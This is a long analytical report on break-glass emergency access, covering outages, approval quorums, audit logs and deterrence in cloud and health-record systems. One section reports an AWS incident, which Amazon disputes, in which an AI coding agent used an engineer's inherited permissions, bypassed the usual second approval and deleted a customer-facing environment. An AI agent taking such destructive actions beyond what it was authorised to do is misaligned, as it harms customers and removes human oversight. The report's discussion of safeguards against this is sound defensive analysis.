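AWS says that MFA stops more than 99% of password-related attacks, and Microsoft says the same about account compromise. These figures are general, and the gain for emergency accounts may be smaller because a password kept in a safe is less exposed to phishing than one typed every day.

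### How Facebook's protections slowed its recovery

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than five hours, as reported in CIR Magazine's *‘Maintenance error’ cause of Facebook outage*. According to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day, someone doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command accidentally cut every connection in it. Facebook's tool for checking such commands should have stopped this one, but it had a bug.

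The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names like facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook had designed these servers to stop advertising their location to the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, so nobody outside could find them even though they were still working.

Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres in the normal way because the network was down. The "out-of-band" access, a separate way in for such occasions, was down too, and the company did not explain why. The loss of DNS also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages.

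Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres, which are protected against intruders. The buildings are hard to enter, and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. It took extra time to activate the procedures that let engineers in and allowed them to work on the servers. The engineers could confirm the problem and restore the backbone only after that.

Restarting the services went more smoothly. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged anything from electrical systems to stored data. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

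Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, wrote that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. He may well be right, but he didn't say how much of the outage the protections accounted for, so outsiders can't weigh the trade-off. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM's cloud division, told Communications of the ACM he found it alarming that the checking tool could be a single point of failure.

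### The independence rule and its price

An emergency route must not depend on whatever has failed. A company can easily break this rule by accident, for example by keeping its root password in a password manager that runs in the same AWS account, or by having the root user's recovery emails sent to a server there. Microsoft tells customers to use a different sign-in method for emergency accounts than for ordinary administrators. If the method needs a network, it should have two paths that can't fail for the same reason.

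Facebook's engineers had lost their network connection. AWS says network access is the requirement companies most often miss when they prepare emergency access to a cluster. If a cluster accepts connections only from a private network, an operator with every necessary permission may still be unable to reach it.

Emergency accounts on AWS can work without the company's identity provider, but they still rely on AWS. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in a database service in northern Virginia disrupted several ways of signing in to the AWS website for about an hour and a half. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports more failed sign-ins for users with their own AWS passwords, while customers who had set up Identity Center in that region could not use it. Root users got errors when they tried to sign in to other regions. Customers also couldn't open support cases.

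A company that had prepared two or three of these routes could have had trouble with all of them at once. Command-line access through another region may have worked better, since AWS reports errors in the service that issues temporary credentials only for northern Virginia. AWS also stores all multi-party approval teams in that region, so a similar fault could delay an approval vote. Companies therefore need to check whether each emergency route would work during each failure they want to survive.

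An emergency credential that works when the normal defences are broken also lets a thief through them. AWS says that break-glass roles must be able to bypass established controls, including the policies that normally limit what an account can do. Microsoft's emergency accounts have permanent administrative power and are exempt from the rules that might stop a suspicious sign-in. Their protection depends on the safe, the hardware key, the second person and the alarm. NVISO has found a gap of about five minutes between a sign-in and the alert. An intruder could use that time to create another administrator account, so the company would have to search for any such accounts as well as disable the stolen credential.

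It is hard to say how often attackers steal emergency credentials. AWS, Microsoft, NVISO and Practical 365 base their advice on the damage a stolen credential could do, and none describes a documented attack on one. Lockouts and slow recoveries are better documented, but that may be partly because customers notice an outage, while a company can keep quiet about a stolen password.

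## How can an engineer act without the second approver?

An engineer who can sign in to a company's systems may still be unable to change anything. Google and some other companies have stopped giving engineers permanent rights over production systems, because anyone who steals an engineer's password can do whatever that engineer can do. Engineers instead request powerful rights when they need them. Privileged-access management (PAM) software grants, limits and records those rights.

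In the system Google described in June 2024, an engineer who looks after a service is an "eligible" member of the group that controls it, which gives no power over the service. To get that power, the engineer must file a request with a business reason and have another authorised person approve it. The engineer then becomes a full member for a limited time, typically less than a day. Google monitors what engineers do while they have this access, and if one opens a command line on a production machine in an emergency, it logs the complete session. For the more sensitive services, the stated reason must refer to a production emergency already under way, and another person must still approve the request.

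A company can create a break-glass procedure by removing the approver from its access process and keeping the other steps. Google's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, which describes a product for cloud customers, suggests letting selected emergency responders perform critical tasks without waiting for approval. The customer can still require them to give a reason.

*Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, a staff guide from the marketing-software company Emarsys, requires an engineer to get approval from a peer or manager during business hours. During on-call hours, the engineer gets full access without approval, though the access still expires and the company still audits it. This rule is easy to follow in the middle of the night, and nobody has to argue about what counts as an emergency. However, an intruder with an on-call engineer's password also needs no approval at night, when colleagues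 are least likely to notice.

### Google's four ways to change a production system

Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, described how their own team at Google decides who may change what. SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep Google's services running. The team ranks four methods and uses the highest one that will work:

1. **Automation.** Software makes the change without a person starting it. Most changes happen this way.
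2. **A guided tool.** A person starts a mostly automated process, for example by pressing a button that undoes a faulty release.
3. **A peer-approved command.** The engineer sends a colleague the exact command and the reason for it. If the colleague agrees, the engineer may run that command once.
4. **Break-glass.** The engineer changes the production system directly, with nobody's approval.

The team uses the third method mostly during incidents. In Beekley's example, one region is having problems that the automation has missed, so an engineer asks to run a command that sends traffic elsewhere. A colleague approves the request, and the process "takes a minute". That is an engineer's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a second approval can be quick if the request is specific and someone is available to read it.

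An engineer may break the glass only when an incident requires an immediate change, the tools can't make it, the approval system is itself unavailable, and the engineer is someone who should have access to the system. Taken literally, these conditions don't let an engineer break the glass just because a colleague is slow to reply. Someone from a central team asks about every use, and engineers practise the procedure regularly because people get worse at things they rarely do.

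The team began enforcing this policy at the start of 2022, and its use of peer-approved commands fell by half compared with the year before. Beekley and Bird gave no figures on whether incidents became shorter or less frequent.

According to Google's 2024 account, the company also requires a colleague's approval for even emergency access to what it calls foundational services, such as critical identity systems. The one exception is for lockouts, when an engineer can act alone using special keys for SSH, a standard tool for opening a command line on a remote machine. Google keeps these keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware, so an intruder who has taken over an engineer's laptop can't use them remotely.

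Engineers need a way to bypass multi-party approval because a faulty update can make the authorization system refuse legitimate requests, much as a failed identity provider can lock out administrators. Barrett and colleagues recommend generally restricting break-glass access to the SRE team responsible for the service.

An engineer could also get around these controls by changing the software that a service runs. Google therefore has a check called Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is the system that runs jobs across its machines). Before a job starts, the check normally confirms that at least one engineer other than the author has reviewed and approved its code and settings. Google explained in May 2024 that a developer can set a flag in an emergency to let unreviewed code run. The flag also works if the check itself has failed and would otherwise block a repair.

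The developer has to give a reason. Google notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service. The log entry points to a snapshot of the code, so a reviewer can later read exactly what ran. At least once a day, a separate process looks for running jobs that break the current rules, including those that started under the flag, which makes a forgotten emergency fix less likely to become permanent.

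Google's description of the flag includes a reason and two notifications but no approver. It is unclear how this fits with the ban on acting alone in foundational services, though Google may well require an approver for the flag there.

A bypass can also remove one approver and leave the other controls in place. Some Google Cloud customers require Google to ask them before its staff look at their data. Google says that during an outage its engineers can go ahead without the customer's approval, but only if they are on the list of people allowed to access that resource. The tools log the access and the engineer's reason, and supported services show the customer a record of it during the outage.

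### Narrow commands and open sessions

Companies must also decide how much an engineer can do after bypassing the approver. Suppose a faulty settings file is making a web server fail at night, and the engineer on call has to install a corrected file and restart the server. Barrett and colleagues compare several ways for an automated tool to do this job, and two of them also illustrate the choice for a human engineer.

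In an open session, the engineer connects to the machine by SSH, using the account that the web server runs under. The engineer edits the file, restarts the server and disconnects. But the engineer could also have shut the server down for good, run a different program in its place or read any data the server can read. If the log shows only that a session began at 2:10 and ended at 2:25, a reviewer can't tell which of these the engineer did.

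Recording the session is a limited safeguard. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many recording methods, such as saving the history of typed commands. A full transcript is better but can be hard to read. Some programs constantly redraw the screen, so the reviewer has to replay the session to understand it, and one SSH connection can carry several sessions whose records are mixed together.

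With a narrow command, the engineer's key can start only one short script. The script accepts a settings file, checks it for obvious errors and restarts the server. The engineer can't browse the machine's files or run anything else. The log records who ran the script and a hash of the settings file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A reviewer can compare this hash with those of the versions in the company's code store. If one matches, the reviewer knows exactly what the engineer installed. If none does, the reviewer can ask the engineer about that file.

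Prior approval is also more useful for a narrow command, because a colleague who approves "install this file and restart" knows what will happen. Approving an open session mostly means trusting the engineer.

A thief could still use the narrow command to install a harmful settings file. Barrett and colleagues suggest requiring a separate signature on the file and an independent limit on how quickly changes can reach the servers. A larger drawback is that somebody has to write the command before the emergency, and a script that installs settings files won't help if the problem is a full disk.

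Google's compromise is the "safe proxy", an intermediary that runs commands on an engineer's behalf. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, can run immediately. Commands that Google considers risky, such as shutting down a service or deleting data, need a second person's approval. Some teams can't predict which commands they will need, so their proxy accepts unforeseen ones if a colleague approves each before it runs.

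Open sessions are then left for the strangest failures, when the proxies and the approval system may both be down. An engineer is also most likely to be acting alone in these cases, so unapproved actions tend to leave the records that are hardest to check. Google logs complete transcripts of lockout sessions, but acknowledges that detecting malicious behaviour from logged commands is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation".

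### Should break-glass itself need a quorum?

Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) argue in *The Data Enclave Advantage* that letting one person skip approval is a mistake. A thief can use standing permissions (broad access rights that never expire) at any time, though companies often justify them by saying that a few people must be able to act immediately in a crisis. Bistolfi et al. conclude that emergency privilege often contributes to the incidents it is supposed to repair.

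The proposed alternative resembles ordinary privileged access management (PAM) with a stricter approval step. An emergency account would have no powers and could be used only to request them. Several authorised people would have to approve the request. The powers would then switch on automatically and switch off again after a very short time, and the security team would receive an immediate alert.

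The evidence for the argument is weaker than the argument itself. Bistolfi and colleagues cite a breach at Microsoft as the result of "exactly this type of elevated access". Earlier in the same paper, however, they describe the account that the attacker first entered as an old test account that had accumulated privileges over the years. Nobody was keeping it for emergencies. Their other cases include stolen passwords at customers of the data company Snowflake and a Toyota database that was open to the public for nearly a decade, and these don't involve emergency accounts either. The cases are good evidence against leaving powerful rights switched on, but they don't show that break-glass access caused a breach. (Two of the three authors work at AlienGiraffe AI and the third advises it, and the paper promotes a design for temporary data access.)

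Even so, much of the proposal is sensible, and Google already does something close to it for foundational services. If the approvers are awake and the approval system is running, an engineer loses little by asking for approval, and the requirement makes a thief's job much harder.

The proposal is hard to follow when no approver answers, and Bistolfi and colleagues don't discuss what should happen then. A company with four engineers can't have approvers on duty in several time zones, as a company the size of Google can, so a rule like Emarsys' may be its only practical option.

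The approval system can also fail during the outage that engineers are trying to fix. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. On 18 November its network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), both repairs took too long partly because the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Some internal systems that others depended on had also gone down.

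Customers had a similar problem in November. Cloudflare's login page uses the company's own test for telling people from bots, and the outage had disabled the test. Customers who weren't already signed in and had no other credentials prepared couldn't change their settings.

Cloudflare had a break-glass procedure, but only a handful of people could use it and it covered few tools. In a May 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare reported that it had built backup authorization routes for 18 key services and made emergency access more widely available. More than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare didn't say how much the access problems had prolonged either outage, or whether the new routes need a second person's approval.

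These outages are a strong reason not to make an approval system depend on the network it protects, but a weaker reason to remove the second approver. Some companies split an offline credential for their emergency accounts between two people. This works during a network failure if both people can be there, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't reach anyone.

A company can therefore require approval for break-glass access when the approval system works and somebody answers, and keep a separate route that one person can use when either condition fails. The separate route needs its own protection, since an intruder might disable the approval system to gain access to that route. Google's offline keys are a reasonable solution because the intruder would also have to obtain the hardware. This also addresses much of Bistolfi and colleagues' objection to standing privilege.

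### When an AI agent has the engineer's permissions

An engineer can also skip the approver without knowing it, by giving a task to an AI coding agent, which chooses and runs commands itself. If the agent works under the engineer's credentials, the access system treats its commands as the engineer's. The agent then has any right the engineer has to act without approval, even if nobody decided that it should.

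Something like this seems to have happened at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require for the change.

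Amazon disputed this account in February 2026. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one region, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The Financial Times had also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". (Outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026 were a separate matter, and Amazon denied that they had led to new approval rules for engineers using AI.)

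The two accounts of the December incident differ more on blame than on the mechanism. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which is compatible with an agent inheriting those permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that person would have had to decide to delete it. In this case, the engineers seem to have approved a task and the agent picked the method.

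Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't replace a second approver, because the person who gives the authorization is normally the engineer using the tool.

The AWS engineer's role was too broad and nobody had declared an emergency, so this was not a break-glass case. A real break-glass right could pass to an agent in the same way if an engineer used it and then let the agent continue in the same session. The alarm would go off, but the reviewer would see the engineer's name and reason beside commands the engineer might never have read.

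Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. One way to cover agents is to attach the approval requirement to the command, as Google's safe proxies do for deletions, so that it applies whether a person or an agent sends the command. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes keeping override credentials out of agents' reach, so that only a human operator can sign an emergency override. The override would then raise an alert and go into a permanent log.

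## Do alarms and later review catch or deter misuse?

An alert and a permanent log do little unless somebody acts on them. The best public evidence on whether people act on them comes from My Health Record, Australia's national store of health summaries, which covers about nine in ten Australians. The national auditor reported on the system's emergency override in 2019, and the privacy regulator surveyed users of the override in 2023.

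By default, any registered clinic, hospital or pharmacy involved in a patient's care can open that patient's record. Patients can set a code that locks the whole record or particular documents, and staff then have to ask for the code. The override lets staff open the locked material without the code for five days. The law allows this when there is a serious threat to somebody's life, health or safety and staff can't reasonably get the patient's consent. It also allows the override when there is a serious threat to public health or safety.

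Australia's My Health Record system has most of the safeguards that designers recommend. It automatically notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs it, of every override. The provider must keep a record of the reasons, according to the *MHR emergency access function flowchart* from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator. Patients can also ask for a text message or email whenever someone uses the override on their record. These alerts reach the person with the most reason to care, but the access history that patients can see names the organisation and not the employee.

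### Overrides that opened nothing extra

The Australian National Audit Office found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1% of all access to the system. Only 8.2% of these overrides opened a record on which the patient had set access controls. The auditors concluded that staff had used the override as intended only in those cases, and that providers needed more training.

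The other 91.8% are not proof of snooping. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record Emergency Access* (2023), a guide for clinic staff, explains that the override displays no further documents if the patient has restricted nothing, so these users could have seen the same documents without declaring an emergency. A snoop would have done better to open the record in the normal way, which doesn't notify the agency. Some of these users may still have had no good reason to look at the record, but their use of the override doesn't show that. It also doesn't show that the 8.2% were justified, since they may have bypassed a restriction when there was no emergency.

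Some staff did deliberately use the override to get past real restrictions. In mid-2019, patients had set a code on only 27,215 whole records, about 0.1% of the total. About one override in twelve involved a locked record, compared with roughly one in a thousand if staff had pressed the button at random.

With only about 200 overrides a month, the agency was able to write to the provider about every one, and it kept detailed records of the answers. But ANAO found that some providers never replied, so the agency couldn't satisfy itself that those overrides were lawful. Other providers' replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. The agency's written procedure covered how to monitor overrides but not how to assess the replies or what to do next. By the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the regulator, although the law requires both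 to report possible breaches. In 2017–18, the regulator received 28 breach notices of all kinds about My Health Record, and none came from a clinic, hospital or pharmacy.

In the Australian case, someone read the alarm and asked questions, but the suspicious answer they got should have led to a report and didn't.

### Clinics that did not know they had used it

In June 2024, the OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access* reported the regulator's survey of 150 general-practice clinics and 150 pharmacies. The agency's logs showed that each had used the override at least once in 2022. The survey received 272 replies, some of them incomplete.

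Of the 222 respondents that answered a question about how often they had used the override that year, 145 (65%) said they hadn't used it. Only 37 gave the right number. Just 28% of respondents said they recorded each use, and almost all of their records looked incomplete when compared with the agency's logs. Fewer than 13% reviewed their system's access logs. Even among the 89 respondents that had a policy about keeping records of overrides, almost half kept none.

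These figures rely on what the clinics told a regulator that can take action against them, and the clinics didn't have to supply any documents. Whoever filled in the form may not have been the person who used the override. The regulator also chose the sample partly to include organisations with high privacy risks, so the percentages don't describe all Australian clinics. The 65% figure is more reliable than the rest because the regulator could compare the answers with the logs. The comparison shows that the answers were wrong, but not whether the respondents didn't know, had forgotten or were reluctant to admit it.

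The survey is weak evidence of how common misuse was. Only 14 respondents gave nothing but unlawful reasons for using the override, but clinics that didn't know they had used it couldn't have known whether they misused it. Another 65 selected the patient's consent as a reason, which may be lawful but isn't an emergency. The regulator's follow-up email told staff not to use the override to check job applicants' vaccination status or when a patient has forgotten the code.

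Sixteen respondents said they had found actual or possible misuse. Six said they had reported it to the agency and five to the regulator, which could confirm only three of those five reports. After the survey, some participants reviewed their own overrides, including some that may have been improper. A letter from the regulator seems to have prompted them to do this when the log alone had not.

Australian providers used the override 6,557 times in 2022, or about 18 times a day, which is still few enough for a small team to phone somebody about each case. Clinics and pharmacies accounted for 37% (2,443) of these uses. (The OAIC gives 24%, which matches the share for pharmacies alone.) The OAIC could not include public hospitals because the law it was using doesn't cover them, but it noted that they may use the override proportionally more.

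Reporting has increased since the audit. ZDNet's *My Health Record imaging services security failed ADHA password standards* reported three breach notices in 2020–21. The OAIC's *2023–24 annual digital health report* (2024) counted 39, 38 of them from health-care providers, and the OAIC's *Digital Health annual report* (2025) counted 18 the next year, all from providers. These notices cover every kind of breach, so they can't show whether misuse of the override rose or fell, but they suggest that providers have become more willing to report than they were in 2017–18.

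The regulator has never sought a civil penalty in court over My Health Record. In 2023–24 it ruled against four providers for inadequate written access policies and ordered three of them to correct the policies. An employee who knew this might have reason to fear dismissal, but not a fine.

### What a same-night warning did

Review can work much better when staff hear about it quickly. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reported a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 staff who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. The centre chose 219 of them at random and emailed them that night to tell them that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access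 was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

Four of the 219 who were warned (2%) did it again before the end of July, compared with 90 of the 225 who were not warned (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as the first, so most repeat offenders were returning to one person's record rather than browsing the hospital's patients. The centre's rules specifically forbade looking up relatives, friends and colleagues without written permission.

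The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so seeing colleagues punished can't explain why the warned staff stopped. They may have feared punishment, or they may have learned that the rule applied to them, and the trial can't show which. It also can't show how much it mattered that the email came quickly, because nobody received the same email a month later.

The trial's result calls for some caution. Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* identifies Nick Culbertson, a co-author of the paper, as chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software that monitors access to patient records. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" but describes a random selection, and MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the registry entry, calls it randomised and names Protenus as lead sponsor. One sentence in the paper's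 statistical methods concerns hospitals' Medicaid costs and seems to belong to a different paper. A gap of 2% against 40% is too large to dismiss because of these problems, but it would be good for people with no commercial interest in the result to repeat the trial.

The trial measured second offences by people the software had already caught. It did not measure how many staff avoided looking at all because they expected to be caught, or cover people the software missed. The staff also used ordinary access rather than an emergency override, and a clinician who has just declared an emergency may react differently to being asked why by email.

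### Leaving reviewers with less to read

Every access that the trial's software flagged was a real violation, but few hospitals can expect that. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) worked with more than 10 million record accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. These had set off over 26,000 alerts for things like opening the record of a neighbour, co-worker or relative. They say that most alerts in such systems are false, and that organisations get far more of them than they can investigate. If a hospital emailed a warning after every alert, most recipients would have done nothing wrong and might soon start deleting the emails unread.

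Software can instead try to clear the innocent cases first. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) observed in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that a hospital's database usually contains the reason for an access. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dr Dave opened her record. An appointment with another doctor explains it only if the database also connects that doctor to Dr Dave. Their program looks for a chain of entries leading from the patient to the employee who opened the record, and can turn any chain it finds into a plain sentence for a patient or reviewer to read.

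Researchers tested whether simple rules could explain why employees opened patient records, using one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. A few rules explained 90% of the accesses. Most of these were repeat accesses, where the employee had opened the same patient's record before. Rules based on appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of first-time accesses, mainly because the database listed the doctor but not the nurses who worked with the doctor.

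Fabbri and LeFevre then had the software infer who works together by grouping employees who open the same patients' records. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care, including medical students on rotation there that week. With these groups, the software explained over 94% of accesses on the last day. With prescriptions, laboratory tests and scans added to the data, the rules that the software discovered automatically accounted for about 73% of first-time accesses.

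Even so, 6% of 4.5 million is 270,000 accesses a week, far too many to read. Many of them were innocent. Accesses by nurses who help with intravenous lines across the hospital were among the hardest to explain, because the data didn't record which patients they had treated.

A more serious problem with treating a repeat access as explained is that it can clear repeated violations. In the email trial, 96% of the unwarned group's further violations involved a patient whose record the employee had already opened improperly, and this rule would have cleared all of those. A hospital could fix this by accepting a repeat access only if the first one had been explained, though the program would then clear fewer cases.

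Inferred groups create a similar risk, because a nurse's lookup of a neighbour could count as explained if the neighbour's doctor happens to belong to the nurse's group. To check for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed in fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With one level of grouping, about 93% of the accesses the program explained were real, but this fell to 66% when they added the prescription, laboratory and scan data. Real snooping would probably be harder to spot than random pairs, since people tend to look up patients they have some connection with.

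The method would also explain a smaller share of emergency overrides than of ordinary accesses. People often need an override because the hospital's database doesn't connect them to the patient, and the program relies on that same connection to explain an access. It could still clear many of the routine exceptions that overwhelmed reviewers in Norway, because staff who moved between departments there left other traces of their work.

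### Who should do the reviewing

A reviewer needs to understand the work and be willing to report a colleague. Barrett and colleagues call these context and objectivity, and point out that they can conflict. A teammate knows why an engineer might need a certain command, but may also be the engineer's friend. An outside auditor isn't a friend, but may want the company to hire them again.

Google partly addresses this with audits by both the teams themselves and a central security group. The team reviews also put some social pressure on engineers to use narrower tools instead of breaking the glass. The central group can add tripwires, which are extra recorded events that few employees know about, so an insider who understands the ordinary logs may still set one off.

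Structured reasons, such as case numbers, let software do some of the central group's checking. Barrett and colleagues say this makes their auditing possible at scale. Google's practice is sensibly designed, but they don't report how many abuses either kind of audit has found, so it's unclear how well the audits work.

Australia had both kinds of reviewer but didn't get the benefit of both. The agency could see that a clinic had used the override, but not whether the patient had been unconscious. The clinic could have found out, but most clinics didn't check. When the agency asked and got no answer, it had no procedure for following up.

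The agency also had an interest in maintaining public confidence in the system it was checking. iTnews' *ADHA sees 'inconsequential' My Health Record data breach notices eroding trust* describes a later dispute over the rule that providers and agencies must report even minor breaches. The agency thought these notices damaged trust for little benefit. The regulator replied that minor cases can expose faults in the system, and that having to report them makes the agency accountable for fixing those faults. Both arguments have some merit, but the regulator's is stronger because the agency had earlier failed to pass on the suspicious overrides.

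The regulator wasn't entirely independent or active either. The agency paid it A$3.6 million under an agreement that ran from October 2017 to June 2019 and called for at least four privacy assessments. The regulator completed none of them in that time, according to ANAO.

### When the threat of review is enough

Yan and colleagues model a hospital auditor and a snoop as players in a game, which helps to show what deterrence requires. Suppose a snoop gains G from an access that nobody reviews and loses L from one that somebody does. If the chance of review is θ, the snoop expects to lose overall, and so stays away, when

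θL > (1 − θ)G.

Suppose a snoop gains 1 if an access goes unreviewed and loses 5 if it is reviewed. If the hospital can review 10% of suspicious accesses, the snoop expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and goes ahead. If the hospital instead shows a warning on a random half of suspicious requests, before the record opens, it can spend all its reviews on accesses that follow a warning. A snoop who sees the warning then faces a 20% chance of review, expects 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and gives up. The hospital stops half the snooping without hiring anyone, but it no longer reviews the other half.

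Yan and colleagues calculated from Vanderbilt's logs that selective warnings of this kind would give the auditor better results than reviews alone, but they didn't test the warnings on staff. A real snoop might back out and try again until no warning appeared. Some doctors with good reasons to open a record would also back out, which the model treats as a loss. In 2018, Vanderbilt introduced a simpler rule, under which anyone who opens the record of a celebrity or other public figure sees a warning and has to give a reason.

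The chance that an override is reviewed depends partly on how many overrides there are. A team that can check 20 a day could check all of Australia's but only a small fraction of a busy hospital's. Narrowing the ordinary access rules too far can therefore weaken deterrence, because it produces more overrides for the same reviewers. Review also deters snooping only if reviewers recognise misuse and report it.

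To deter misuse, a penalty has to fall on the person responsible, so the log must identify that individual. In Australia, the log shows patients only the name of an organisation. Penalties can also fall on the employer instead of the individual. Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington State, paid $240,000 after security guards looked through patients' records, according to The Hospitalist. Such penalties give hospitals a reason to watch their staff, but a guard tempted to look would care more about losing the job.

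It is unclear how large a penalty has to be to deter misuse. In the email trial, a warning had a big effect with no punishment yet attached. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one medical centre in Taiwan, found that the certainty of punishment had less influence on staff who thought the hospital was monitoring them closely. Perhaps people who feel watched need little further threat. However, the survey asked about intentions, and people may not act as they say they will.

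Even strong deterrence sometimes fails. When it does, a delay in review does less harm if someone can still repair the damage, as with an engineer's faulty settings file, than if the damage can't be undone, as when an employee has read a patient's diagnosis.

None of this deters a thief using someone else's credential. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021), Yeng, Nweke and colleagues warn that an attacker with a health worker's access can exploit the override to reach more records. They propose software that learns normal staff behavior and flags deviations, but they tested it on simulated logs.

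A warning may not reach the credential's owner. Masson reports in *Michigan Medicine notifies patients of health information breach* that an attacker took over an employee's email account on 23 December 2021 and used it to send phishing emails. The employee didn't know until 6 January. If the attacker had also opened patient records, a same-night email like the one in the trial would have gone to an inbox the attacker controlled. An alarm therefore also needs to go to a second person, preferably by another channel, and that person must be able to cut off access quickly.

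People who are willing to be caught are even harder to deter. An employee may have already resigned, been offered more money than the job is worth, or decided that the act is worth being punished for. Yan and colleagues assume that a snoop caught by the auditor ends up worse off than one who never tried. If that isn't true of someone, even a 100% chance of review won't deter them, and the organisation has to block the act beforehand, for example by requiring a second approver.

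## What does waiting for a quorum cost, and what does it buy?

An emergency continues while the organisation waits for a second approver. A small model helps compare the harm from that delay with the protection a quorum gives. Its inputs are invented, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay refunds to customers. Five holders are entitled to give a stop order, which halts all or part of the system. In a real emergency, the system is paying people who aren't owed money. A wrongful stop is a stop order given when there is no real emergency, whether because of malice, a stolen credential or a mistake. The company can let any one holder stop the system or require three of the five to agree.

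### How long the answers take

An alert goes to all five holders at once, and each answers independently after an average of m = 10 minutes. Response times follow an exponential distribution, so a person who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as they were in the first.

With five people still to answer, the first answer comes five times as fast as one person's would, after an average of 10/5 = 2 minutes. Four people are then left, so the second answer takes another 10/4 = 2.5 minutes, and the third another 10/3 = 3.3 minutes. The expected wait for the k-th of n answers is

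m × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)].

This gives 2.0 minutes for one holder and 7.8 minutes for three. Engineers use the same formula to predict how long a program must wait for enough of its machines to finish. *Minimizing Latency for Secure Distributed Computing* (2017) credits the formula to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi.

Some waits are much longer than the average. The variance formula in *On the Delay-Storage Trade-off in Content Download from Coded Distributed Storage Systems* (2013) gives a standard deviation of 2.0 minutes for one answer and 4.6 minutes for three. In about one emergency in 50, the third answer takes more than 20 minutes.

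The person who notices the emergency is often a holder, who could stop the system at once. A quorum would also need two of the other four holders to answer, which takes 5.8 minutes on average, so it adds the same delay as before.

The delay is proportional to m. Beekley estimated that a colleague's approval at Google takes about a minute, and if every holder were that quick, the quorum would add only 35 seconds. But response times are unlikely to be independent, since at four in the morning all five holders may be asleep and answer late.

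### How many errors get through

Suppose each of five holders has a 1% chance per year of giving or approving a wrongful stop. If one holder can order a stop, the chance of a wrongful stop in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If three must agree, the chance is about 0.001%. Suppose also that each holder has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency. At least one of the five will then recognise it in 99.97% of cases, but at least three will in only 94.2%.

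| Approvals needed (of 5) | Average wait (minutes) | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Real emergencies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.001% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 12.8 | 0.000005% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 22.8 | practically zero | 32.8% |

(The waits assume that every holder who answers approves.)

Requiring a second approver prevents about 98% of the wrongful stops and adds 2.5 minutes. Requiring a third prevents nearly all of the few that remain, but with three approvers the company misses about one real emergency in 17.

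*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses this trade-off for organisations that accept or reject projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it. In a hierarchy, it needs approval at every level, and in a committee it needs k approvals out of n. Requiring more approvals lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones. Here, a justified stop corresponds to a good project and a wrongful stop to a bad one.

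The best k depends on how much harm each error does and how common each kind of project is. If members are equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random would break even, Sah and Stiglitz show that simple majority is best. If bad projects are more common or more harmful, the organisation should require more approvals. If members almost never approve a bad project, one approval is enough.

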